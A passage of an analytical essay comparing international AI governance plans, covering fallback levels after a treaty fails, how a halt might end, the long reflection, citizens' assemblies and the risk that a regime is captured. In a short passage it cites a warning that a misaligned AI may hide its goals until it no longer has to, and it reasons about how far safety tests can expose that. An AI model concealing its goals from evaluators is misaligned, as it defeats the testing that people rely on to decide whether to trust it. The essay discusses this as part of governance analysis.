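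Plan A also limits what each side would have left after a collapse. Each country keeps chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in proportion to the compute it had before the deal. This reserve makes the destruction of everything else easier to accept. Over time, governments could add safer items to it, such as chips with a trusted model permanently built in.

The split of compute between the two countries is a weakness. By Davidson's figures, the United States would have nearly twice as much compute as China in 2040, and ten times as much if only cold storage survived. An American government that wanted to dominate AI could gain by provoking a collapse, and China would have good reason to object to the terms before signing. Equal stocks would remove this incentive but would require the United States to give up its lead for good. A compromise might start at the old proportions and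 move slowly towards the current ones, so that neither side gained much by breaking the agreement in any particular year.

### What to fall back to

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs enough for a strong international agreement. Plan B doesn't need foreign consent, but it needs an American government that treats a lead in AI as a security priority and lets companies use some of that lead for safety. In Plan C, the government does little, and the leading company uses its own lead of a few months for safety. In Plan D, even the company is unwilling, so safety depends on a few worried employees. *AI 2040* changes some details, most importantly by adding sabotage of Chinese AI to Plan B.

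These levels can also serve as fallbacks after an agreement fails. The signs in the last column are suggestions and would need numbers and dates before anyone could use them.

| Level | Who is still willing to act | What the planner does | Sign that it is time to move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both governments | Restart inspections and freeze the ceiling until the dispute is over | A government misses the agreed date for readmitting inspectors and then expands its training |
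| B | The American government | Protect model weights, tighten chip controls and spend the lead on safety | Officials stop enforcing safety rules, or the lead becomes shorter than the safety work |
| C | The leading company | Delay the riskiest training and give outside evaluators full access | The company releases a model that failed its own tests |
| D | A few employees | Use safety measures that cost the company little time, and report dangers to the public | None: the task is to rebuild support for a higher level |

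Governments should try a reduced version of Plan A before Plan B. In comments collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says the plan would still do much good if governments carried it out only partly or badly, and that verification and very strong transparency are its core. If two governments can no longer agree on a ceiling, they should therefore try to keep inspections going. New START broke down in the opposite order, as Russia stopped allowing inspections but nominally kept the limits. The sabotage in Plan B would make it almost impossible to save part of the agreement, so planners should hold it back at least until talks have failed.

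Governments should decide in advance which signs would show that an agreement is failing, because officials in a crisis will find reasons to wait. Disruptions with innocent causes must not count. Under New START, the pause in inspections during the pandemic was reasonable, but the failure to restart them in 2022 was a warning, more than three years before the treaty expired. An AI agreement might collapse with much less notice, especially in the mid-2030s, so planners should also watch for earlier signs, such as a company starting to buy chips for use after a collapse.

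Political will can also rise after an agreement collapses. A serious accident under Plan C might make governments willing to try Plan A again, so planners should keep the draft treaty and the chip register up to date.

Preparing for failure could make failure more likely if each side reads the other's preparations as a plan to leave. The assurance game introduced at the start shows when this happens. In that game, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 37.5% likely to do the same. Some preparations, such as defences against cyberattacks and better protection for model weights, mostly reduce the harm to a state whose rival breaks the agreement. If they improved that state's payoff from −2 to −1.6, the threshold would fall to about 17%. Other preparations, such as a secret stock of chips, help the state that leaves first. If they raised the payoff for racing alone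 from 2 to 2.6, the threshold would rise to 60%.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. American military leaders feared that the Soviet Union would suddenly resume testing in the atmosphere, so President Kennedy promised to keep the laboratories strong, improve detection and maintain the ability to resume such tests quickly. These promises helped win over the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States kept test facilities ready in the Pacific for years, in plain view of the Soviet Union, and never used them to break the treaty.

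## From a stable regime to longer-term deliberation

If an agreement lasts for ten or twenty years, governments will have to decide how to use the time. Every plan sets much of it aside for alignment research. Scher and colleagues would also use it to address mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power, and they expect leaders to want years for these problems even if alignment turns out to be easy. Some philosophers would also use the time to consider the larger question of what kind of future people should want.

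### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosopher Toby Ord describes three stages in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then enters the Long Reflection, a period for working out which future would be best. Finally, it sets out to achieve that future. Ordinary life, including science and politics, would continue during the Long Reflection, and people could act before the debate was over. But he thinks they should be confident of the general direction before taking any step they could not undo, such as changing human biology on a large scale.

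William MacAskill, another philosopher, gives a similar account in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He describes a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is. He calls this debate the long reflection because the question deserves so much time. He reasons that if people might spend five minutes choosing where to have a two-hour dinner, a civilisation that could last millions of years might reasonably spend centuries on this question. At the dinner's ratio, a civilisation with a million years ahead of it would spend about 42,000 years, so the comparison is a better argument for patience than for any particular length of time. MacAskill thinks a real long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

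A pause for alignment has a narrower purpose than the long reflection, which is about what goals to give AI. The pause gives researchers time to learn how to make AI reliably pursue whatever goals people give it. They could finish this technical work before anyone had started on the moral question. That would be dangerous, because a government could use an AI that reliably keeps its goals, including bad ones, to enforce today's values indefinitely. Unlike an alignment pause, the long reflection can't be ended on the basis of experimental evidence, because no experiment can show that people have settled what is worth wanting.

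MacAskill's more recent idea of "viatopia" depends less on a separate period of debate. A viatopia is a society that can steer itself towards a very good future without first knowing what that future is. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is low, people with different moral views can live by them, and nobody has closed off the main options. The long reflection would be one version, and a group of democracies that often disagree but have agreed to avoid irreversible actions might be another.

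Viatopia is more useful to a planner than a utopia because governments can start building it while they still disagree about what the final society should look like. But the idea is vague enough that almost any government could claim to be on course. A planner would need more specific tests, such as whether an opposition party could still win power or whether a later government could reverse a given decision.

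Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes several ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy once AI can do all human work, postponing decisions about space, slowing the intelligence explosion, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Most of these fit the plans described so far, but making institutions temporary is in tension with a halt that might need to last decades.

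### How the plans end

Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* depends on a science of intelligence that does not yet exist. It calls for a "metrology" of intelligence (a reliable way to measure it) and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. Andrea Miotti discussed what a mature version of such a science would look like on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone uses it, and Phase 2 would need a similar ability for AI.

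Phase 0 lasts at least 20 years, so nobody has to start building as soon as 20 years have passed. The International AI Safety Commission, which the treaty would create in Phase 1, is the natural judge of whether the science is ready. The Commission could ask developers to predict a model's abilities from its design and then check the predictions on small models. A decision to proceed would be fairly easy to reverse at first, because regulators could withdraw a licence while the systems were still weak enough to switch off.

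Scher and colleagues leave open the details of how their halt would end, but suggest four conditions for ending it. Alignment researchers would have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves. Experts would agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. Development would proceed cautiously in a single, globally monitored project. Leaders could add conditions on matters such as unemployment. Since the Executive Council acts by consensus, the United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions were met.

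The track-record condition is hard to meet under a halt, because researchers can build a record only on the models they are allowed to train. Ten years of success with models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would be weak evidence about systems far more capable than people. The council would probably have to raise the limit in small steps and require new evidence at each one, so the end of the halt would look much like Plan A.

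The halt might also end without meeting any of its conditions. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A government in that position would decide out of fear, with incomplete intelligence about its rival. AI Futures Project's preferred version of Plan S, which *Executive summary* quotes, is designed to end: the world stops, spends several years planning a safe path and then resumes. This is more realistic about how long agreements last, but several years of planning may not produce a safe path.

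Plan A has the most elaborate ending, which 80,000 Hours describes as following several stages of alignment work. Developers first build strong controls, with separately trained AI systems monitoring one another. They then produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, and their research leads to new systems that people can understand much better or even prove safe. If the work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

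If Plan A succeeds, governments transfer ultimate authority to AI around 2040. Speaking only for himself in *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander divides government into a "sovereignty layer" and a "policy layer". AI would take over the sovereignty layer, which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. People would keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions. But if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

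Alexander's reason is that the dangers of going slowly come mostly from people, who might break the agreement, run a secret project or start a nuclear war. Once trusted AI can prevent these things, there is much less need to hurry. In the story, superintelligence arrives soon after the transfer, but he says this is for narrative flow, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure.

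This order is awkward for anyone who accepts Ord's argument, because giving AI control of the world's weapons is the kind of irreversible step he would want people to think about first. Yet a long reflection would depend on that step for the safety it needs. In *AI 2040*, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and the transfer happens two years later. That leaves voters little time to understand the evidence, and many of them would be relying on AI to explain why they should trust it.

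The evidence would have to be extraordinarily good. In the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo warns of failures that become visible only when it is too late, because a clever misaligned system may hide its goals until it no longer has to. Suppose that before testing, experts give a system a 60% chance of being aligned. An aligned system passes the tests 99% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the system has an 88% chance of being aligned, which is much too low to trust it with nuclear weapons. To reach 99%, the tests would have to catch about 98.5% of misaligned systems. Kokotajlo does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

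A more cautious version would give AI a veto over launches instead of control of the missiles. Alexander's example requires only a veto. People could keep the power to remove it through a slow procedure, perhaps two votes five years apart in every nuclear state, so that a would-be dictator could not remove it quickly. A misaligned system with a veto could still do harm by weakening deterrence, but it could not start a war with those missiles.

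| Plan | Who would decide | On what evidence | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 2 | Most naturally the treaty's commission | A science that predicts what a system can do before anyone builds it | Yes at first, by withdrawing licences |
| MIRI's halt | The United States and China by consensus | Years of success in alignment, expert agreement, controls on misuse and one monitored project | Yes, until a system is too capable to stop |
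| Plan S, as Plan A's authors prefer it | The governments in the deal | A plan for a safe path, after several years of thought | Yes at first, as with MIRI's halt |
| Plan A | The governments in the deal, advised by AI | Alignment methods that people can understand or prove | Probably not, once AI controls the weapons |

### A one-month convention

Forethought, a research group in Oxford where MacAskill works, has proposed a much shorter period of deliberation. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin, and would hold an international convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not use the time to steal model weights. Forethought presents the idea as a rough sketch and does not plan to develop it further.

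A panel of leading experts would decide when the month began, using benchmarks of AI ability, investment and economic growth as guides. The ideal moment would be early enough that no country was yet far more powerful than the others, but late enough that politicians could see what was coming and had better AI to help them.

The delegates would draft several treaties at once. Some would deal with AI itself, including how fast to develop it and who may have it. Others would cover new weapons, claims to resources in space, the legal status of AI systems that might be conscious, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They would also discuss the oceans, because deuterium in seawater could fuel fusion reactors. Forethought prefers one convention to many because these issues would arise together and affect one another.

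A one-month pause is much easier to agree to than a ten-year one. If McGuire is right that the United States leads China by eight months, it would give up only an eighth of its lead by pausing for a month. The convention could also extend itself or postpone particular decisions, such as who owns what in space. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work past the threshold unless the government kept its promise.

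But a month is very little time for such an agenda. Delegates in San Francisco took two months to complete the United Nations Charter in 1945, although the main powers had already drafted much of it the year before. The Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate, from 1973 to 1982. Forethought replies that most of the work on a constitution is often done before the convention meets, and that a scheduled event would give researchers a reason to start. This is a good reason to write draft treaties now. It also means the convention would mostly choose between texts others had prepared.

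The balance of power is a bigger problem. Forethought thinks the United States would probably still make the main decisions, as it did when it wrote most of the UN Charter. Countries with no real vote might stay away, and the treaties might not bind the United States for long if it then became far stronger than every other country. Forethought suggests the delegates could agree to develop AI further only through an international project. That would help, but it is the hardest item on the list to negotiate in a month.

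A reader of the proposal worried that the panel might declare an explosion merely because AI had passed some benchmark. The reader also noted that governments that doubt the explosion will come may promise more now, since they do not expect to have to keep those promises. The conditional treaties described earlier have the same advantage, and such a treaty could trigger the convention, among other things.

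### Citizens' assemblies and AI advisers

A convention of diplomats would represent governments. Several countries have used citizens' assemblies to find out what ordinary people think after careful discussion. Members are chosen by lottery to reflect the population. They hear experts, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Ireland has the best-known example. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's near-total ban on abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. In the assembly, 64% of members favoured allowing abortion in early pregnancy for any reason. Many commentators thought this far too liberal for the electorate, but in a referendum the next year 66% voted to remove the ban from the constitution.

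Other assemblies have had less influence. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. The proposal won nearly 58% in a referendum but needed 60%, and in a second referendum four years later only 39% of voters supported it. People who had not taken part evidently did not feel bound by the assembly's decision. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world discussed climate change, but no government had to act on its advice.

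Assemblies can also work under authoritarian governments, within limits. In 2005 the Chinese town of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to rank 30 public works projects, and officials funded the ones the residents ranked highest. The residents could choose between roads and sewage works, but they weren't asked whether the Party should choose the officials. A worldwide assembly on AI would have to discuss questions much closer to that one.

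AI could help with the discussion itself. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of a system that reads people's opinions on a divisive question and drafts a statement the whole group might accept. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The study measured whether people agreed more, but not whether they were right.

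Plan A relies heavily on AI advisers, which Alexander hopes will develop from today's forecasting systems. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also lists better AI for reasoning, coordination and decision-making among its priorities. People can learn whether to trust a forecasting system by scoring its answers to questions that are settled within a year or two, such as whether a new tax will raise as much as the government claims. They can't score advice about what humanity should do over the next thousand years this way.

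AI also cannot greatly speed up the part of deliberation that people do themselves. Kokotajlo said in the July interview that AI might think 100 times as fast as people, but that society would change more slowly than this implies because people would still think at their usual pace. AI could write a century's worth of argument about the future in one year, but nobody could read it all and form an opinion in that time.

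One of Plan A's authors would therefore leave much of the philosophy to AI. He wrote in the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement that AI systems might become good enough to solve nearly all the philosophical problems, and that using them for this is basically the right move. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, however, argues that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI, because some decisions, including what values to give it, come before AI is capable enough to help.

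### Whether a long reflection would freeze the world

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in a 2021 essay on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that many small choices push in the same direction and within a few decades produce changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, no government decided that American cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them now would cost a fortune. To prevent irreversible change for centuries, someone would have to control a vast number of ordinary choices. Only a world authority much stronger than any government in history could do that, and it might stop most change of any kind.

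The usual reply is that the long reflection need not cover ordinary choices. Governments would reserve only a few decisions for it, such as giving AI control of weapons, claiming other star systems, or creating enough digital minds to outvote everyone else. This reply is convincing for space, because a regime could monitor rockets without interfering in daily life. The Antarctic Treaty has done something similar since 1961. It froze rival claims to the continent instead of settling them, and countries later added a mining ban, which any of the main parties can ask to review from 2048.

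The reply is weaker for cultural change. If a billion people came to depend on AI companions for friendship and advice, their values might change permanently, even though each person could reverse their own choice. A regime could prevent this only by restricting private life, which would prove Hanson right. A sensible long reflection would therefore have to allow for some permanent changes that nobody approved.

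A very long reflection would also need a regime far more durable than any so far. To have a 90% chance of lasting 500 years, the regime's yearly risk of failure could be no higher than about 0.02%, roughly one twenty-fourth of the risk for Nyarko's typical treaty. Planners have no evidence that they can build a regime that durable. They would do better to aim for a few decades of careful thought and let later generations decide whether to continue.

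Others doubt that more discussion would lead people to agree. Philosophers still disagree about ethics after more than two thousand years of argument. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about a third preferred an ethics based on duties, slightly fewer preferred one based on consequences, and somewhat more preferred one based on virtue. Ord anticipates this problem and, if disagreement remains, would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

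In the comments on the announcement of Plan A, several readers discussed coherent extrapolated volition, under which AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One reported the common objection that a version of yourself who had thought for a thousand years might be so alien that you would not want to be bound by its wishes. He suggested that AI should instead do what such future selves would do to help your present self, and only where many simulated versions agreed. This change is an improvement, but it might leave AI very little to do on the questions that divide people most.

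AI could also prevent people from changing their minds. Another participant imagined believers telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful to their religion. Some would do this out of conviction and others to prove their loyalty, and the practice could spread until whole communities had made themselves immune to argument. Banning it would interfere with religious freedom, but allowing it would let each generation fix its members' beliefs for life.

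However, people can live together without agreeing. European states fought over religion for generations and eventually settled for tolerating one another, without deciding which church was right. A long reflection could be worthwhile if it produced rules for coexistence in the age of AI, such as a right to leave any community and a ban on torture, even if it never determined which future is best.

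### Who might capture the regime

*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes two opposite ways humanity could lose its ability to choose its future. A small group may capture that ability, or competition may gradually weaken it until nobody is in control. An international regime protects against the second danger by giving someone the power to stop a race, but that power also increases the danger that a small group will capture control.

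The invented figures below compare a regime with weak powers and one with strong powers over 20 years. Collapse means the race resumes, and capture means the people in charge use the regime to rule permanently.

| | Weak powers | Strong powers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of collapse | 5% | 1% |
| Yearly risk of capture | 0.2% | 1% |
| Collapses within 20 years | 63% | 17% |
| Captured within 20 years | 3% | 17% |

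The stronger regime has a 67% chance of surviving, compared with 34% for the weaker one. But a captured regime is a permanent disaster, while a collapse may not be, because governments can try again. With these figures, the stronger regime is the better choice only if at least about 30% of collapses would lead to another race that ends in permanent disaster.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is much worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a strong argument against doing nothing but a weaker defence of any particular set of powers, since governments could halt AI with more or fewer safeguards for their citizens.

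Advanced AI would also remove a protection against tyranny. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even a democracy could become an autocracy once its economy and army no longer need people. It suggests developing advanced AI through a multilateral project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in the chip supply chain, so that no country could become dominant.

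**Expiry dates.** Forethought's advice to make global institutions temporary is sound in principle, but if limits on AI ended automatically, the race could restart on a known date. A treaty could instead keep the limits in place until governments lifted them, while the enforcing institution's emergency powers would lapse and its senior officials would have to leave after a fixed term. Members can still remove an expiry date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This made permanent a treaty that recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states.

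In the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could change the rules alone, so neither could easily use the regime against the other. This would not protect people from both governments acting together. A court or an assembly chosen by lottery could have the right to reject new surveillance powers, though it would need a budget and members that the two governments could not control. The regime might also become impossible to reform. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would take away its veto.

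Deliberation means little unless people can argue that the regime is mistaken. This is difficult when the monitoring equipment that finds forbidden training could also let governments read private conversations, and when a research ban could make some technical criticism illegal. At the least, critics need a legal way to take secret evidence to someone outside the agencies they are criticising. They also need enough private computing power to use AI without being watched.

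Plan A's epilogue shows how difficult it is to leave choices open. In it, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would buy up these claims, making the distribution of wealth at the time advanced AI arrived permanent. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies in the 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to the people who soon controlled the economy. The essay proposes either banning sales or allocating nearby resources now and leaving those farther away for later generations. AI Futures Project has considered a similar gradual approach, releasing 10% of the resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. Gradual release seems better than a ban on sales because people could correct a bad rule before it applied to everything. It would still require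 a regime that could stop anyone from taking the remaining resources early.

MacAskill calls this problem the lock-in paradox, since people may have to make some institutions very hard to change to keep everything else open. The US Constitution locked in one rule temporarily and another indefinitely. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and made that clause unamendable until then. When the date came, Congress imposed a ban. The Constitution also gave every state an equal number of senators, which no state could lose without its own consent. That rule has no expiry date, and California still has the same number of senators as Wyoming, despite having more than sixty times as many people.
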